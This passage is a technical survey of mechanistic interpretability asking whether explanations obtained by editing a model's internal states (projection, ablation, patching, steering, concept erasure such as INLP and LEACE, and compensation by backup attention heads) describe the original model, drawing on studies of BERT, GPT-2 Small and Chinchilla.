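# Do explanations obtained by editing a model's representations describe the original model?

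## How editing a model's representations is used to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers can inspect every weight and every intermediate number in such a network, but they lack a description of what those numbers do that a person can follow. One common way to get such a description is to change some of the intermediate numbers partway through a run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the result with that of an unedited run. If a change at a certain place turns "is" into "are" in the output, the researcher may conclude that the network represents singular and plural there.

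That conclusion is about the original model, the network as it runs normally, but the observation comes from the edited model, the same network with some of its internal numbers changed. The inference from the edited model to the original needs an argument, and researchers have repeatedly disputed it.

### States and components

Nearly all these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and the whole vector at one layer and token position is called a state.

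*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack as a running sum. Each layer takes in the state, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The state at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. MLP layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, each of which computes a single number. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token.

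Components communicate only through the sum, so a change at one layer can affect every layer after it. The sum also has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that connect components to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A property such as grammatical number may therefore lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, or in a subspace spanned by several such directions.

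### Readable and used

The simplest way to look for a property in a state without editing it is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the state. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe that receives the states for "The cat meows for dinner" and has to output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the probe succeeds on new text, parts of speech can be read from the states.

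A flexible enough probe can score well by learning the task itself, whatever model supplies the states. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and check whether the probe can learn those too (described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). Even if the probe passes this check, the information it finds may be a by-product of something else the model computes, and later layers may ignore it.

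*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model's states and what the model uses, in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experiment started with a probe that separates true from false statements. It split the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Disabling features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Disabling the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and disabling random features flipped 1%. Telling the first two groups apart required an edit,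 because the probe's weights alone don't distinguish them.

### Four kinds of edit

Write h for a state and h′ for the state after the edit.

Projection removes a direction. If w is a vector of length one, the edit is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

where w·h, the dot product, measures how far the state extends along w. Afterwards that reading is zero for every input. Projection is the usual means of erasure, which aims to make a chosen property unreadable from the state.

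Ablation disables a component. If a is the output of an attention head or a neuron, the edit is

a′ = c

for some constant c. The choice of c matters. Zero is the bluntest option, and the component may never output it on real text. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two while cutting models down to the parts needed for one task, and found that under zero ablation more components had to stay for the model to perform well. An average can mislead later layers as well, since they process it as they would any other value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) therefore picks the constant that costs the model least performance, and puts any further loss under the other methods down to misleading information in the inserted value.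 A further variant, resample ablation, replaces the constant with the component's output on some other input.

Patching combines two runs. The researcher runs the model on a source input, records a state, and inserts part of it into a run on a base input:

h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of the matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace, and multiplying a vector by PPᵀ keeps only the part that lies in that subspace. If the subspace is the whole space, h′ is the source state.

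Steering adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α that the researcher sets:

h′ = h + αv

A two-dimensional example illustrates all four. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates patching with the inputs "The manager", which takes "is", and "The managers", which takes "are". Suppose the first input produces the state (2, 1) and the second produces (1, −2), and that a probe has found grammatical number along the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along w is then 2 for the singular and −1 for the plural. For the ablation, suppose the singular state is the sum of (1, 0) from earlier layers and (1, 1) from one attention head, whose average output is (0.5, −0.5).

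| Edit to the state for "The manager" | Calculation | Edited state | Reading along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Projection | (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Zero ablation of the head | (1, 0) + (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Mean ablation of the head | (1, 0) + (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| Patching along w from "The managers" | (2, 1) + (−1 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |
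| Steering with v = w and α = −5 | (2, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, −3) | −3 |

Steering with α = −3 would have produced exactly the patched state. But in patching, a real source input determines the size of the change, while in steering the researcher chooses it.

### What a successful edit supports

Suppose that after the patch the model continues "The manager" with "are". This result is direct evidence for only the first of three claims that are easy to confuse. The first and weakest claim, about capacity, is that changing the state along w can change the verb. A stronger claim, about mechanism, is that in an ordinary run on "The manager", the model picks "is" because later layers respond to the reading along w. The third is a prediction about the original model on a real input that nobody has tried, for instance that it will continue "The manager of the shops" with "is" as long as the reading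 stays positive.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims with a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an everyday question for each rung: what we can infer about a disease from a symptom, whether taking aspirin will cure my headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped it.

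Joshi and colleagues consider a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict from a layer's states which prompts the model will refuse, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the state makes the model refuse, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The edit shows that one route is sufficient to produce refusal, but other routes may be too. A steering vector that reliably produces refusals does not identify the mechanism either, because it may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's natural computation.

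Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what it would have produced, whereas nobody can rerun yesterday's headache without the aspirin. Joshi and colleagues still place ordinary patching on the middle rung, below counterfactuals, because it lacks a structural model of what stays fixed while the activation changes. Their objection seems too strict for claims about a particular vector, but it is a strong one for claims about a concept. A rerun can show what happens when a state loses its component along w. This shows what the model would have done without any representation of refusal only if the researcher already knows that w and refusal are the same thing. According to the conference abstract of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, interventions support cause-and-effect claims but not necessarily predictions of a model's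 behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported. Most often, these claims described a patching or ablation result with words such as "encodes", "performs" or "the circuit". The figure doesn't measure how many claims are false. It is also uncertain, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the primary annotations, and agreement among seven models on the strength of each claim fell short of the threshold the team had set in advance. The share falls to 47.0% if phrases like "the circuit" are treated as naming habits. Even so, the wording of about half of these claims could lead a reader to take evidence about an edited model as a description of the original.

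### A formal meaning for "faithful"

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the original model produces its behaviour. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) make this testable. They treat the explanation as a small algorithm with understandable variables, pair each variable with a set of activations or a subspace in the network, and make matching edits in both. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every edit in a specified set, editing the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating the edit and making it in the algorithm.

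Geiger and colleagues' main edit is the interchange intervention, which patches activations in the network and makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. For example, in one task the input is four shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Each has one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so the answer to both is False. If the algorithm's result for the second pair in the base run is replaced with its value from the source run, both pairs count as matching and the answer becomes True. If the network follows this algorithm, patching the activations paired with that result must also change its answer to True. Geiger and colleagues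 built a small network by hand that passes every such test. For a trained network, they use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspaces to patch by optimising for agreement with the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely agree perfectly, so researchers report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (interchange interventions performed)

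If base and source are always the same input, no state changes and IIA is just accuracy on the task. Any evidence beyond that accuracy comes from edited runs. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on which edits researchers test, how often they test them, how they compare the outcomes, and how they average them. An IIA of 95% therefore describes the original model only as far as the chosen edits are informative about it.

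In the shapes example, the explanation describes the original network, because the edit puts the network in a state that it reaches by itself on a real input. The hand-built network processes the two pairs in separate groups of neurons, so the patched layer is identical to the one it would compute for pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle. In a large language model, an edit is not guaranteed to produce a state that the model would reach by itself.

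### Two ways an edit can mislead

The edited state may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any state the original model produces on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes realistic edited states as a fundamental assumption of these methods, and finds that edited states are often unrealistic for the model. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example singular subjects always give states near (2, 1) and plural subjects give states near (1, −2). The projected state (0.8, −0.6), the steered state (−1, −3) and the patched state (0.2, −1.4) then resemble neither, even though the patched state's reading along w came from a real run. Averages can also be off-distribution. Mueller relays an example in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which no input produces. This is harmless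 if later layers are unaffected by the directions in which the state has moved. It is damaging when, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes, the edit activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states, and this pathway produces the output the researcher hoped to see. The mechanism claim would then be false even though the capacity claim is true.

Compensation has the opposite effect and makes a working component look idle. Mueller borrows a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle still breaks, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds that neither mattered. In a network, a second component may also stay inactive while the first is working and take over only when an ablation removes the first. Experiments on attention heads had already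 found this pattern when Mueller wrote. Mueller expects ablation to detect the first component in this case, but it will do so only if the second replaces it partially, because a complete replacement hides both. One remedy Mueller suggests is to ablate components in combination, but there are soon too many combinations to test. The other is to activate a component on inputs where it is normally inactive, as well as disabling it where it is active. This second test forces the component to a value it would not have taken on that input, and so risks an off-distribution state.

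## Removing grammatical information from BERT

BERT is a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. A linear probe can identify a word's part of speech from BERT's states with over 90% accuracy, but this doesn't show whether BERT uses part of speech to predict words. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tried to test this by erasing the property from BERT's states. If BERT relies on a property, its predictions should get worse after the property is erased. If they don't change, BERT probably doesn't use the property in the computation after the edit. Both inferences assume that the edit removes the whole property and nothing else.

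### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues erased the information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced as a way to strip gender from word vectors. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the states. The classifier's weights form a matrix W with one row per class. INLP then projects every state onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0, so that this classifier can no longer use the states to predict the property. Other directions usually carry some of the same information, so the next round trains a new classifier on the projected states and projects again. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common class.

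The experiment erased six properties of each word from BERT's last layer: coarse part of speech (12 classes), fine part of speech (45 classes), dependency label (the word's grammatical role, such as subject or object), named-entity label, whether the word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. Removing any directions from a representation can hurt predictions, so a control run removed the same number of directions chosen at random. Before any edit, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, a high figure because it could see the word it had to predict.

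| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class), % | Directions removed | Words right after random removal, % | Words right after erasure, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
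| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties to predict words and does not use phrase boundaries at this stage. The evidence is good for coarse part of speech, where erasing the property did far more harm than removing random directions. The evidence is weak for dependency labels, because erasing them removed 738 directions from a BERT state of only 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive.

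Probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property hurt performance. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87), but this is weak evidence because, with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.85 would have missed the usual threshold for significance. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, since a probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information did no harm.

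A further experiment hid the word that BERT had to predict, which lowered its normal accuracy to 57%. Erasing coarse part of speech then cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In sentences the researchers inspected, "and", "of" and "a" turned into "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such errors if the edit had affected grammatical information and not just damaged the states in general.

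### What linear erasure misses

INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. Suppose a state has two coordinates, each equally often +1 or −1, and the property is their product. The product is +1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the average state is (0, 0) for both values.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces the erasure method of the same name, proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a property exactly when every class has the same average state. Training normally minimises a convex loss, and the average of a convex loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average state. If all classes have the same average, no linear classifier can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the state and always gives the same output. In the example, where the property is whether coordinates a and b (each +1 or −1) agree, INLP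 would find nothing to remove and LEACE would leave every state unchanged. Yet the next layer could recover the property with two neurons, because |a + b| − 1 equals +1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ.

The theorem covers losses, but not every use of a linear score. For example, the rule "a + b is greater than 1" still sorts three of the four states correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that equal averages do not guarantee that a linear score fails on AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks members of one group above members of another.

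The problem also arises in practice. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender association had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. BERT's later layers can also recover erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above it, the probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than they did without the erasure. If erasing a property from an early layer does no harm, that is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the property.

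### What erasure takes with it

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, described the opposite error, in which erasure damages a feature that merely correlates with the property. They proved that a probe can rely on such a feature even when the property's own features allow perfect accuracy. Their proof is for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest states.

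They illustrate the result with a model that predicts a person's profession from a state with one gender coordinate, g, and one profession coordinate, p. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| Group | State (g, p) | Share of data | State after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 1) | 40% | (0, 0) |
| Women | (3, −1) | 10% | (2, −2) |
| Men | (−1, −1) | 40% | (0, 0) |
| Men | (−3, 1) | 10% | (−2, 2) |

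The sign of g alone identifies gender, with a margin of 1. But a probe that weighs g and p equally also separates the groups, and its margin is √2, so training selects that probe instead. Projecting out its direction sends 80% of the states to (0, 0). A profession classifier that uses only p can no longer predict those people's professions, and a second round of INLP would remove the information that remains. From amnesic probing, we would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender. The random-direction control would probably not reveal the mistake, because a random direction seldom aligns with the correlated feature as closely as the probe's direction does.

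Kumar and colleagues then tested classifiers that they had kept from using the property. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words, which are common in contradictions. They trained this classifier only on examples with a single value of the property, so it had no reason to learn the property and INLP should not have changed its accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two sets of tweets, where the property was the author's gender or race, it fell below 60%.

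Elazar and colleagues included a second control for this kind of problem. They attached the correct label to each erased state, as a learned vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the output step. If the lost property alone explains the damage, accuracy should recover. Accuracy rose to 92.7% or more for five of the six properties, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels had also removed other information. Recovery is weaker evidence than failure to recover because, as they acknowledge, the retrained output step may use the label to compensate for other lost information.

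### The smallest change that blocks linear classifiers

INLP causes so much damage partly because it removes hundreds of directions. By the theorem about averages, far fewer are enough. To block every linear classifier, an edit only has to make the class averages equal, and the averages of k classes differ along at most k − 1 directions. Many edits achieve this. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance moved:

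h′ = h − A⁺QA(h − μ)

Here μ is the average state. The matrix A rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, Q keeps only the part of the rescaled states that correlates with the property, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original state.

The rescaling lets LEACE use other coordinates to work out how much of a coordinate's value comes from the property. Suppose a state is (z + n, n), where z is the property, +1 or −1, and n is an unrelated quantity that averages zero. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so ordinary projection sets that coordinate to zero, which removes n from it as well as z. LEACE subtracts only z and leaves (n, n). If z = 1 and n = 3, projection turns the state (4, 3) into (0, 3), and LEACE turns it into (3, 3).

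Even LEACE must change correlated features, because any feature whose average differs between the classes has to change. In the profession example, it turns (1, 1) into (−0.4, 0.4). The profession reading keeps its sign, so the classifier still gets the answer right, but the reading falls from 1 to 0.4.

Mean projection, a simpler method related to INLP, removes for each class the direction from the average of all other states to the average of that class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection stopped linear classifiers from identifying the class about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did. It also found that most of INLP's effects came after INLP had already stopped the classifiers.

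Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing with all three methods. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties they studied, while the other two methods removed 41, 45 and 12. Some of INLP's directions overlapped, since a state has only 768 dimensions. Each cell below gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions. Unedited BERT predicted 94.1% correctly.

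| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP lowered accuracy less than random removal did for two of the three properties, so by the method's own standard it gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal barely lowered accuracy, and erasing a property always lowered it more. Adding the correct labels back raised accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for dependency labels after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, though they say repeated runs gave similar results.

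Repeating the experiment with LEACE strengthens the claim that BERT uses these properties but undermines the earlier estimates of how much it relies on them. Erasing dependency labels caused a drop of 87 points in the original study and 7 points with LEACE. Dependency labels had looked most important, but fine part of speech matters most with LEACE, at 23 points.

The choice of eraser can also change where in the network a property seems to matter. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP had removed 360 dimensions and LEACE 17. The paper also erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models. For Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that also blocks linear classifiers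 raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts from token frequency alone. A researcher who used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much LLaMA depends on part of speech.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Elazar and colleagues named two goals for an erasure. It should remove all of the property (completeness) and leave everything else intact (selectivity). *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores both between 0 and 1. Its test case is verb agreement in BERT, in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The edit targets the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and should not affect the number of the nearer noun, "keys".

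The scores come from validation probes. Canby and colleagues trained these on different sentences from the probes that guide the edits, and chose the sentences so that the two nouns' numbers were uncorrelated. This was to stop the validation probes from making the mistake that Kumar and colleagues described. If a validation probe gives probability p to "singular" after an erasure, then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

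which is 1 when the probe is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. For a counterfactual edit, which tries to turn singular into plural or the reverse, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to the new value. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the other probe's output about "keys".

In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A completeness of 0.33 means the probe could still give one of the two grammatical numbers a probability of about 83%. RLACE, another linear eraser, scored about the same (0.30 and 0.78). AlterRep, a counterfactual edit, did best, with 1.00 and 0.72. It uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes the state across their boundaries instead of flattening it onto them. Counterfactual edits that follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe were fairly complete (0.73 to 0.89) but much less selective (0.37 to 0.40).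 They did better in layers 1 to 9, where they had the best combined scores of all the methods. At every layer, counterfactual edits were more complete than erasure.

A validation probe, however, may be unreliable on erased states. It is trained only on natural states, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so nothing in its training shows how it should respond to an erased state. Canby and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the low scores of erasure, and take it as a reason to doubt that removing a property altogether is a meaningful edit. The completeness formula also lowers the score for any confident answer, right or wrong, so a probe that is confident about an unfamiliar state makes the erasure look incomplete. A probe may also follow a direction that the model does not use.

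Canby and colleagues checked the scores against BERT's behaviour. Unedited BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. Edits with higher combined scores generally reduced this accuracy more, and AlterRep reduced it almost to zero at most settings. This suggests that the probes of the last layer detect something that affects BERT's output. They did not run the same check on earlier layers.

### Erasing nonlinear information

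The product of two coordinates shows why an eraser that also blocks nonlinear readers would be useful. *LEACE* conjectures that such erasure is generally infeasible without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, have since come close to it in practice. They train one network to compress a state into a code of 512 numbers and another to rebuild the state from the code and the property's value. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence, linear or not, between the code and the property. Because the second network receives the property separately, the code can omit it but must keep everything else needed for the reconstruction.

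On BERT's states for short biographies, new nonlinear probes recovered gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the larger group. They still recovered profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with roughly 80% from untouched states. These figures somewhat overstate the method's typical performance, because Simai and colleagues trained each version five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. Statistical tests on two sets of tweets also found some remaining dependence between the code and the author's dialect. Samples of 1,000 never revealed it, but samples of 5,000 did in 13 of 20 cases on one set and 10 of 20 on the other. The theory behind the method assumes that the property to be erased is independent of the information to be kept. When the two are related, as gender and profession are in Kumar and colleagues' example, no method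 can fully erase one and fully preserve the other.

A more basic drawback of the code for explaining a model is that the model can't run on it. Rebuilding a state that later layers can use requires supplying a value for the property, which makes the edit counterfactual. The rebuilt states can still disrupt the model. When Simai and colleagues inserted rebuilt states at every step while the language model Qwen2.5-7B was generating text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the states without changing the property did similar damage, so the problem was the reconstruction.

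They also trained new probes on states after simpler edits meant to change a property. In Qwen2.5-7B, a new probe classified untouched states by whether they came from a toxic prompt with 86.8% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.2% after an edit that shifts one group's average onto the other's, and to 100% after steering with a fixed vector. Adding the same vector to every state could not have made the groups easier to separate, so these edits presumably moved the two groups differently, which added information about the group each state came from. An edit that also matches how the states spread around their average reduced accuracy to 71.3%, about the level achievable from the prompt's topic alone. But that edit is reversible, and after the researchers undid it, a probe reached 84.9%.

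Simai and colleagues also tried these three edits on gender in Llama-2-7B. The edits made the model favour words of the target gender in 81% to 93% of cases. Fresh probes still recovered the original gender from the edited states with 89% to 99% accuracy, compared with 78.1% from unedited states. A model's output can therefore follow the new value of a property even when the edit has made the old value easier to recover from its states.

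## Deleting attention heads and finding that others make up for them

Ablation removes the contribution of a chosen component, whereas erasure removes a property from a state, whichever components put it there. If ablating a component hardly changes the output, researchers usually infer that the model did not need it. A 2022 experiment cast doubt on this inference. When researchers disabled the three attention heads that seemed to write the answer to a simple task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the model kept giving the right answer.

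### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In the indirect object identification task, a model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured GPT-2 Small's preference by the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The task has since become a standard test case for editing methods, including the disputed practice of patching a single direction.

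Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit, a subset of components that carries out the task, containing 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this information to keep the model's attention away from "John". Three name movers then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

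To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads then raised the logit of "Mary". They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers even before the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a somewhat larger drop from ablating the same three heads, 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11%. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

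Backup heads also make it harder to test a circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablated everything outside it. But a complete explanation should also keep matching the model when researchers ablate the same heads in both. They searched for sets of heads that would break this match and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits. A circuit can therefore reproduce the original model's answers and still lack components that the model uses when other heads are ablated.

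### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with what the same layer produced on other prompts.

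Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need.

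Changes in later layers accounted for the difference. After the ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the top prediction than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace lost ones. Late MLP layers, which lower the top prediction's logit in the original model, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect was most closely related to the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers.

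Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it makes later components add 1.4 more than before. The logit then falls by only 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. A researcher who ranks heads by the effect of ablation would place this head below one that adds 1.0 and whose ablation later components don't compensate for.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to describe two possible origins of the 1.4 logits. Either a backup goes from contributing 0 to contributing 1.4, or a component that had been cancelling part of the head's output goes from −1.4 to 0. The ablation gives the same result in both cases. If there is a backup, 0.6 understates what the head does in the original model, because all 2.0 logits reach the output. But if another component was cancelling part of the head's output, only 0.6 of the 2.0 logits reached the model's output, so the ablation correctly measures the head's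 net effect.

### Compensation for single heads

Disabling a whole layer is a drastic edit, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single heads on general text in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The paper used resample ablation and looked mainly at the 2% of tokens to which each head contributes most. In every family, many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect.

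The compensation was partial on average but varied widely between tokens. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's own contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect on a token barely predicted what ablating the head would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this, and they identified two.

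Part of the compensation comes from the final normalization, which divides the last state by a number proportional to the state's length before the model computes logits. Ablating a head usually makes the state shorter, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 20, of which the head contributes 1.0, and the ablation makes the divisor smaller by a factor of 1.02. The new logit is 19 × 1.02 = 19.38, a drop of only 0.62, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Normalization can also reverse the sign of a result. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where only normalization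 could respond, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been raising it too.

The other mechanism works through a small number of MLP neurons. Many of them lower the right token's score in the original model and do so less after the ablation, like the cancelling component that goes from −1.4 to 0. In Llama-7B, of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer, the one that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

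The role of normalization led Rushing and Nanda to suspect that much apparent self-repair is a side effect of putting the model in states it never reaches by itself. They had at first assumed that models have mechanisms whose purpose is self-repair. They also doubt that backup name movers are a separate kind of head. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names with nothing ablated, and they begin to do so on the indirect-object task if given the states that the name movers normally receive. Perhaps several heads can do the job, and the later ones contribute less when the state indicates that an earlier head has already done it.

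### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation has a general explanation, which lies in the original model. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

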